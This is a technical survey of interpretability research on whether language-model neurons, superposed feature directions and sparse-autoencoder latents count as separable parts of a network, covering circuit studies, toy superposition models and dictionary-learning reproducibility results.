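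RelP also corrects for double counting. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of which has passed through a nonlinear function. If the two factors are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each factor by its gradient credits each with 12, for a total of 24. RelP halves each credit so that the two add up to the output.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, about as good as the SAE circuits. The approximations affect only which neurons the team selected, because the team evaluated the circuits on the original model. Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the team selected them without paired sentences. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, circuits built from hidden activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs, and performed about as well as SAE circuits.

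### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Agreement needs only one distinction, between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues also tested a task with an intermediate step, giving the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had used learned dictionaries to find a circuit for this task in another model.

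For the Dallas question, the procedure selected 257 neurons. The team used automatically written descriptions to pick out 23 of these by hand and sort them into six groups, named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Anthropic had found. The team then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group had no such effect.

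The team varied the strength of one neuron in the "say a capital" group from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions. On more than half of them, some setting made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. So single neurons can change a modern language model's output in a large and intelligible way, at least within one kind of question.

Selecting the neurons by hand weakens the case somewhat, because the 23 chosen had especially meaningful descriptions and the other 234 are also part of the circuit. The team also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and were always active. That is reasonable for finding what is specific to the task, but the model may still use those neurons to do the task.

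### Do the neurons keep their roles?

A small circuit can consist entirely of polysemantic neurons. Imagine testing a neuron that responds to clocks and tall birds on a set of photographs that contains clocks and no birds. It will behave like a clock detector. The agreement sentences are similarly narrow, and Arora and colleagues' own analysis of one circuit includes neurons that do quite different things elsewhere. An activation in Llama can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two often have different meanings:

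| Neuron | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | English "it" | Russian nouns and pronouns such as "person" and "who" |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | The end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural verb and noun forms in other languages |
| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese, less cleanly | Plural subjects in English |

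The table does show a pattern, since most of its entries relate to grammatical number. A part can also have more than one function, as the tongue does in eating and speaking. But if a neuron's role depends on the input, an explanation has to include what in the network determines that role, which a list of neurons for one task doesn't provide.

A list of neurons also leaves out the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues traced connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed around 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In *ADAG* (2026), the same team automates how neurons are grouped and described. This helps with the large number of neurons, but it makes the group, rather than the single neuron, the unit of explanation.

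Neurons also cover only the MLP blocks. In the 200-neuron result, the candidates for ablation were MLP neurons, so the attention heads still moved information between words as usual. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so it has no neurons of its own. A complete account would need another unit for what the attention heads read and write.

The most direct follow-up compares neurons with transcoders, which are sparse dictionary models trained to reproduce what an MLP layer computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and keep only the strongest few dozen for each word. In an automated test of interpretability, neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it also used weaker ones. This may explain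 part of the disagreement over neurons, because a description based on a neuron's strongest activations can be accurate and still miss much of what the neuron responds to.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLP layers with their strongest neurons and checked how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions were poor until the researchers trained a linear correction to the output. With the correction, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders. This supports neurons as the units that matter for behaviour, though the correction is itself a small learned model, and using neurons was supposed to avoid the need for one.

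Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders often relearn a model's existing neurons. In the later layers of several models, around half or more of all latent activations came from latents that closely matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. Some of these neurons have a known function. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that matched those neurons, and ablating the latents' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

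The rediscovered neurons were much rarer in early layers, and neurons were poor detectors of very specific properties. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the best unit fired on the phrase in the text that activated that unit most. The best transcoder latent did so for 75.6% of phrases, and the best neuron for almost none. To translate the Russian word for "red", a model used three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder had latents for red that combined two to four neurons. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents the additional properties that transcoders find.

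This evidence suggests that some neurons, especially in later layers, are good parts when strongly active, but it doesn't support treating every neuron as a part with one role.

### Training networks to have cleaner neurons

If ordinary training produces neurons with mixed roles, researchers can change the training. An earlier attempt used an activation function called SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer suppress one another, so fewer are active at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that automatic descriptions of neurons in such networks were accurate in early layers but became gradually less accurate in later ones.

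Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. The sparsity also gives the stream something like a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

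The team then tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections, making it simple enough to check by hand, unlike most circuits in language models. A node here can be a neuron or a single coordinate in an attention head or the residual stream. One neuron was active on any opening quotation mark. A second was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determined the closing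 mark.

In another task, the network had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did. It would have been hard to predict this without understanding something about the mechanism.

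Even in these networks, only some of the nodes in the string circuit had a single meaning across all the training text. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a similar test to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse networks are interpretable, far more than in ordinary ones.

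Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary network of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the network less capable. The team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the network interpretable, and doubts that such networks will ever match the most capable models.

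It is less clear whether the results apply to ordinary networks. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, though different mechanisms can produce the same error. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the coordinate for the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and carried the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary network much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

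The team calls these results preliminary. Training had pushed the two networks to correspond, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. The team also notes that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder. It translates one coordinate of the sparse network into a direction in the ordinary one, which can involve many coordinates. Better bridges might reveal parts of ordinary networks, but those parts would probably not be single neurons.

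## Does superposition rule out localization, or only the neuron as its unit?

Gao and colleagues used a lot of extra computation to get networks with cleaner neurons, so ordinary networks presumably gain something by having neurons with mixed roles. According to the superposition hypothesis, they gain room to represent more properties. A language model can use a vast number of properties, from the names of minor politicians to the conventions of a programming language, and most of them matter in very few texts. Under the hypothesis, the network represents each property as a direction in activation space, and fits in more directions than there are dimensions by letting them be slightly off right angles.

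A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features that use these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another, because when one is active, the activation vector also has a component along the directions of others. A network can tolerate this interference if its features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, because most pairs of features are then rarely active together.

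If the superposition hypothesis is true, no choice of axes will give every feature its own axis. This raises the question of whether the network has separate parts at all.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data, so that they knew what the features were. The input x lists the strength of each feature, which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it:

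output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of directions i and j, which is how much feature j adds to the output for feature i. The network adds a constant bias b before the ReLU.

Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were sparser. When all the features were usually active, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

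The pentagon is simple enough to work through by hand. Take five unit vectors 72 degrees apart. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. Setting b to −0.309 for every feature gives these outputs:

| Active at strength 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
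| Features 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network clearly recovers a single active feature, but its output is too low. Networks that Elhage and colleagues trained correct for this with longer vectors. (A length of about 1.2 with a bias of −0.447 would restore the output to 1.) The network also recovers two neighbouring features when both are active. But when features 1 and 3 are active, they suppress each other, since 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 is negative, and each adds 0.309 to the output for feature 2. The output therefore omits both active features and includes feature 2, which is inactive.

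How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs, and about half of those pairs are neighbours, which do no harm. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs.

We can also compare the networks by turning on each feature alone at strength 1 and adding up the squared errors over the five cases. A network that stores two features perfectly and ignores three has a total error of 3, whereas the pentagon has an error of 5 × 0.309², or about 0.48. Without the ReLU and the bias, the pentagon's error would be 7.5, so a purely linear network does better to drop three features. The ReLU turns negative interference into zero without adding error, and the bias removes small positive interference.

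### Rotation, storage and computation

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The earlier pair of units that mixed brightness and size was a rotated code, which a change of coordinates undoes exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains polysemantic neurons under superposition by noting that the axes fixed by the architecture need not match the feature directions learned in training. This is correct, but it applies equally to a rotated code. Superposition differs because there are too many features for any rotation to separate.

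The pentagon is an example of superposed representation, or storage. The network puts features into a small space and gets them out again, but does nothing else with them. This raises a question about where representations are. Computation in superposition is the stronger claim that a layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. It raises the question of whether an operation can have its own part of the network.

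Elhage and colleagues made a first attempt to demonstrate computation in superposition by training networks to output the absolute values of their inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution for 100 features needs 200 neurons, two per feature, but the networks had only 40. With dense inputs, each neuron served a single feature, and the less important features had no neurons. With very sparse inputs, every neuron served many features, and the network approximated more absolute values than it could have computed with separate neurons for each feature.

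### More operations than neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how to do this for a logical task. The input has m features, each on or off, and the network must determine for every pair whether both are on. The obvious solution uses one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair, so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

In the alternative construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds up how many are on, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. To find out whether A and B are both on, a later step averages all the neurons whose subsets include both. Suppose there are 20 of these. If A and B are the only active features, each neuron outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are on, only the neurons that also read C respond. If two of the 20 do, the average is 0.1, which is close enough to 0. Each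 neuron helps to check many pairs, so none is dedicated to A and B.

If every input feature has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m. Errors accumulate across successive layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the interference. With these added layers, deep circuits with m features per step need a width of roughly m^(2/3).

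These results apply to very large m. The proof of the first uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸, which for 1,000 features is already over five million, far more than one neuron per pair. So the proof shows that sharing neurons takes fewer of them than one per pair once m is large enough, but it gives no reason to expect this at 1,000 features.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument to show that sharing also has a limit. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of m′ outputs, depending on its weights. The same outputs can be listed in m′! different orders, so the weights must store about m′ log m′ bits to specify one order. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). For a million outputs, that is about 4,500 neurons,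 ignoring constant factors. Merely representing m′ features could take exponentially fewer neurons, a number proportional to log m′.

Hänni's team uses fewer neurons for the all-pairs task, but there is no contradiction. Computing every pair in a fixed order is a single function, so the weights don't have to encode a choice among functions. The vectors that read off individual pairs also don't count towards the size of the network.

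Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their limit and makes no errors when few features are active. For the case they consider most realistic, they give each output its own "computational channel", a group of neurons that receives that output's inputs and overlaps with other channels. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports finding overlapping channels in several small trained networks. Although the channels interfere and the neurons are polysemantic, the paper fully explains these networks by identifying the channels from the weights.

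Trained examples need checking, though. In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to the path that carried inputs past the neurons, which had accidentally mixed a little of every other input into each target. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it, so the network had probably learned to exploit the mixing.

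Later experiments removed the mixture and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. Squared error is almost the same whether a network gets one feature right and ignores another (errors of 0 and 1, total 1) or gets both partly right (errors of 0.7 each, total 0.98). With fourth powers the totals are 1 and 0.48, so the second outcome is clearly better. The resulting networks handled all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven of the 50 neurons for each. This looks like real computation in superposition, though it took an unusual training objective to produce.

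Not every trained network has such tidy groups. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes a network that learned the all-pairs task densely, with every neuron useful for every output. This is probably the hardest of these cases for assigning operations to parts.

### Do real networks use superposition?

Elhage and colleagues offer mostly indirect evidence that real networks use superposition. Their toy networks develop both clean and polysemantic neurons, as real networks do. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where one would expect the detected properties to be sparser. Many toy neurons also have one main feature and several weaker ones, so only their strongest activations look clean, which resembles what Shabalin and Piotrowski later found in language models. However, the superposition hypothesis was meant to explain polysemantic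 neurons, so these findings are more a good fit than an independent test.

A better test of superposition would show that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues found two-word phrases that small sets of neurons represented but no single neuron did. A rotated code with no more features than dimensions could produce the same result. Learned dictionaries come closer to counting features. The one for Claude 3 Sonnet contained about 12 million interpretable features, and its makers thought this was probably far from all of them. But researchers choose how large a dictionary to train, and Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear how much the success of such dictionaries supports the superposition hypothesis.

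There is also a hint in GPT-2, where small changes to an activation vector hardly affect the output, as one would expect of a network that filters out interference. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write more confidently of "ample evidence" for superposition. Large language models seem likely to use it, but the evidence doesn't establish how much of their computation depends on it.

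Polysemantic neurons may have causes other than superposition, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists several. Training may reach a messy solution even when the network has room for a clean one. Two properties that usually occur together may share a neuron because separating them would improve performance little. In some tasks, neurons that mix properties are useful. For example, a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers approximates the formula xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. Its neurons respond to combinations of x and y, although there are only two inputs and no superposition.

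Some features may also not be directions. If every feature were a direction, scaling up a layer's whole activation vector should make the same content stronger. But in InceptionV1, scaling one layer's activations changed the network's answer for an image from "cougar" to "fire screen". The post doesn't demonstrate that any of these alternatives explains polysemantic neurons in a real network, though it also says superposition probably explains a substantial share of them. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that noise or a training penalty can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident, even without a shortage of dimensions.

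### The argument against localization

Suppose, then, that a network does use superposition throughout. The case against localization would go like this:

1. To localize an operation is to assign it to a part that carries it out.
2. Different operations have different parts only if one can separate those parts, at least in principle.
3. The parts of a neural network are its neurons.
4. In superposition there are more features than neurons, so features must share neurons, and a typical feature depends on many of them.
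5. So the operations have no separate parts, and localization fails.

Bechtel and Richardson had allowed that a system might work in this way.

The usual reply is that the third premise is false, because a mechanism's parts need not be neurons. In the pentagon, neither coordinate belongs to any one feature, but each feature has a definite direction. Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which every feature would have its own neuron. On this view the parts exist, but they are directions rather than individual neurons in the network we observe.

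The reply is completely right for a rotated code, because removing one feature leaves the others unchanged. It is less convincing for superposition, because the fourth premise is a problem for directions too.

### What directions can and can't do

A basis gives every vector exactly one set of coordinates. Five directions in a plane are not a basis, so the activation vector alone does not determine which features are active. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 at full strength add up to the same vector as feature 2 at strength 0.618. All five together add up to zero, the same vector as when no feature is active. No later layer can recover the difference. We prefer to read the first vector as feature 2 only because we expect few features to be active at once. The division into features therefore depends on which inputs occur as well as on the network.

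Interference also makes it hard to intervene on one direction alone. Suppose only feature 1 is active, and an experimenter ablates feature 2 by removing the activation vector's component along direction 2. Although feature 2 was absent, the output for feature 1 drops from 0.691 to 0.595, and the output for feature 5 rises from 0 to 0.25. The experimenter could instead subtract the strength that the network reads out for feature 2, which is zero, so the outputs would correctly stay the same. But this relies on the readout, which is wrong when features 1 and 3 are active together.

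Features can interfere much less in a high-dimensional space than in a plane. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.01. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with another feature is typically about 0.1, which a bias can mostly remove. With 10,000 active, the interference would be about as strong as the feature itself. Training can reduce interference below what random directions would give. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, with the features in each set always occurring together. The features in each set ended up nearly at right angles to each other, so those most likely to be active at the same time interfered least. On a narrow range of inputs, such a network may behave almost as if it had an ordinary basis.

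Shared neurons are a different kind of problem, because the nonlinear function acts on neurons and not on feature directions. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the check for A and B uses 20 neurons that also check other pairs. Each pair has its own set of neurons, though the sets overlap, and the checks can all work if few of them are active at once. But removing the neurons that check one pair would also weaken the checks for several others.

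This is still localization of a sort. An operation can have a definite location even if that location overlaps with others, and removing the whole group would damage that operation more than most others. But the operation can't have exclusive use of its hardware, and the part doesn't meet Glennan's original requirement that parts be removable. The weaker standard, near-decomposability, can still be met, but only while few features are active.

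The dense network that learned the all-pairs task may not divide even into groups of neurons. If every neuron helps with every output, every operation uses the same group, and only the weights a later step gives the neurons distinguish one operation from another. One could call each set of weights a part. But Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network with random weights already contains, for every pair of features, a direction from which one can read whether both are on. Nobody trained that network to check pairs, and nothing in it uses the answers. Localization therefore requires both a direction that carries the right information and something later in the network that reads it.

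So superposition does not refute localization, but the reply that only the neuron fails as a unit is not yet justified. It assumes that features are sparse, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. If features are active on most inputs, the network would either need nearly perpendicular directions for them, which would leave little superposition, or have to tolerate constant interference, and then there may be no separate parts to find.

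## Are the directions found by sparse dictionary learning parts of the network?

Sparse dictionary learning assumes that few features are active on each input. Many combinations of directions can give the same activation vector, as in the pentagon, so the method penalizes combinations that use many dictionary entries or use them strongly. Finding a sparse combination does not show that the network divides its activations in the same way.

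### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

Several groups tried the method on language models in 2022 and 2023. The best-known study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. It trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents to reconstruct 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons.

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder, which turns f back into an approximation of h:

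f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The b terms are learned constants. Each latent has one row of W_e, which determines when it is active, and one column of W_d, which is the direction it adds to the output. A latent with an activation of 3 adds three times its decoder direction. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the output is from the original vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations, so training pushes most latents to zero. The decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations smaller and directions longer, without setting more latents to zero. A common later design, the TopK SAE, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for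 each input.

The sparsity penalty makes a latent's activation slightly too low even when its direction is exactly right. If the true strength is a, training minimises (a − f)² + λf over the activation f, which gives f = a − λ/2.

A latent also has both an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and they often differ. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two, or an angle of 60 degrees. (Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.) Some difference makes sense under superposition, because the best direction for detecting a feature has to avoid interference from neighbouring features. Researchers usually mean the decoder direction when they talk about a latent's direction.

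Bricken and colleagues examined a few latents closely, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team fed the model a list of numbers and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script. No neuron was equivalent to this latent, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

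The SAE is trained only on activations, not on how later steps use them. If changing a direction affects the output in the way its label suggests, that is therefore evidence that the direction is part of the network. But the team chose these latents partly because they were easy to test, and it took no position on whether models are made of such features or features are just a convenient description.

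### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders instead. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the input x of an MLP block and tries to produce the block's output:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

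Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z₁, z₂ and so on are its latent activations. In a blind test on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents.

Transcoders are mainly useful for tracing circuits. The effect of one SAE latent on another in a later layer passes through many neurons, so it has to be worked out again for every input. If transcoders replace the MLP blocks, the direct contribution of latent i to the input of a later latent j is simply

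zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the first latent's decoder direction and eⱼ is the second latent's encoder direction. If zᵢ is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. Only zᵢ depends on the text, and the dot product is a fixed connection between the two latents. Dunefsky and colleagues could thus learn about some latents without running the model. For one latent in GPT-2, the word pieces with the strongest connections included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects mainly Polish surnames.

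Ordinary transcoders often need a chain of similar latents when several layers add to the same signal. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for the MLP block at that layer and at each later layer. The transcoder approximates the output of the MLP block at layer ℓ by summing the contributions of all latents from layers 1 to ℓ.

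An attribution graph uses these latents to explain the model's output on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs. Researchers run the model and record which latents are active, how each attention head distributes its attention, and how much each normalisation step rescales the vectors. They hold the attention and rescaling fixed, which makes the direct effects between active latents linear, so each connection is an activation times a fixed weight. They then remove the weakest nodes and connections. The Dallas–Texas–Austin circuit mentioned earlier came from such a graph.

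The latents never reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so the graph also has error nodes that add back the difference. These nodes guarantee that the graph matches the model's output on the prompt it was built for, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Opinion of SAEs has since become more divided. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which SAEs did poorly on practical tasks or failed to generalise. Joshi and colleagues describe a move towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results instead of by whether they explain the model. A dictionary can give good results even if its latents are not parts of the network. Much of the evidence on whether latents are parts comes from training more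 dictionaries and comparing them.

### Do the latents depend on the size of the dictionary?

Bricken and colleagues use the term "feature splitting" for cases where a larger dictionary has several latents in place of one. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and their dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

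The splits were meaningful. One of the three latents responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit latent also made another digit less likely as the next token, which is correct because two digits in a row would normally have formed a single token. The team suggested that there may be an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. However, latents from smaller dictionaries merged as well as split, so the dictionaries didn't form a neat hierarchy.

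In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some latents mostly duplicated what the smaller dictionary already had, and adding them tended to increase its error. Adding others tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

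The team also trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. With 2,304 meta-latents, about four of them active at a time, it explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 decoder directions. The latent for Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When a language model was given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

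These results are strong evidence against the idea that one dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, but weaker evidence about which items the network represents as compounds. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and a network could represent Einstein as a single item whose direction lies close to those of related items.

Still, there is good reason to suspect that SAEs combine features that the network keeps separate. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" by perpendicular directions, and both are active at strength 1. Two latents, one for each feature, can reconstruct the vector with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent can reconstruct it equally well with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to have latents for common combinations, even if the network only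 uses colour and shape separately.

The same incentive produces feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A dictionary may have a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". It can reduce total activation by including the "starts with L" direction in the "lion" latent. The general latent then stays off for "lion", so someone who read only its label would wrongly expect it to fire on every word that starts with L.

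Nested dictionaries, often called Matryoshka SAEs, are one response to absorption. They are trained so that the first few latents can rebuild the activations on their own, as can a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The first group is too small to include a "lion" latent, so a general latent in it has to cover lions too. This removes some of the incentive for absorption, but researchers still choose the sizes of the groups.

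### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only the seeds differed. They paired the latents of the two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time making the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This test is fairly generous, since it allows angles of up to about 45 degrees.

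Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. When nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the latents in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

On average, the unshared latents were harder to interpret, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. So a single dictionary can miss interpretable directions that another finds.

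Earlier work had suggested that the results depend less on the random seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of this kind used smaller dictionaries and the original ReLU design with a sparsity penalty. They also found this design more consistent than TopK.

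In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents reappear across runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The 75% figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

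Removing the stable latents damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned fragments of words more often (39%, against 11% for stable ones). Seed dependence is therefore less of a problem for the latents that most affect the model's predictions.

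Gerasimov and colleagues think that the unstable latents often divide up the same region of activation space in different ways. The directions of the unstable latents occupied a smaller subspace than those of the stable latents, and the subspace from one run approximated the subspaces from other runs well. However, its effective dimension was still around 60% of the whole space's, so the runs shared a very large region.

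Researchers have also tried to make the dictionaries more consistent across runs. Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should prioritize this. Gerasimov's team pooled latents from many runs, initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, so improving consistency need not reduce accuracy.

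Finding the same latent in different training runs does not show that it is part of the network. The replication of Bricken and colleagues' study found that about 60% of its latents were very rarely active and had almost the same encoder direction. Training with a second seed produced nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nobody could work out what the direction meant, and these latents barely improved the reconstruction. A commenter suggested that it was the direction in which a latent would be active least often, which would make it a reproducible product of training the sparse autoencoder.

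Bricken and colleagues also compared two transformers trained from different random seeds. For each latent in one model's dictionary, they found the latent in the other's with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that latents are less specific to one network than neurons are, although each latent had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512, which could have raised the latents' correlations. The similarity between latents might also partly reflect the text, since both models were trained on the same text.

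### Random networks and random directions

If an SAE mainly finds patterns in the text, it should also find interpretable latents in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling their model's weights. Many of the latents responded to single tokens, and the team found the others hard to interpret.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to versions with random weights. For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, then used it to judge which marked words activated that latent.

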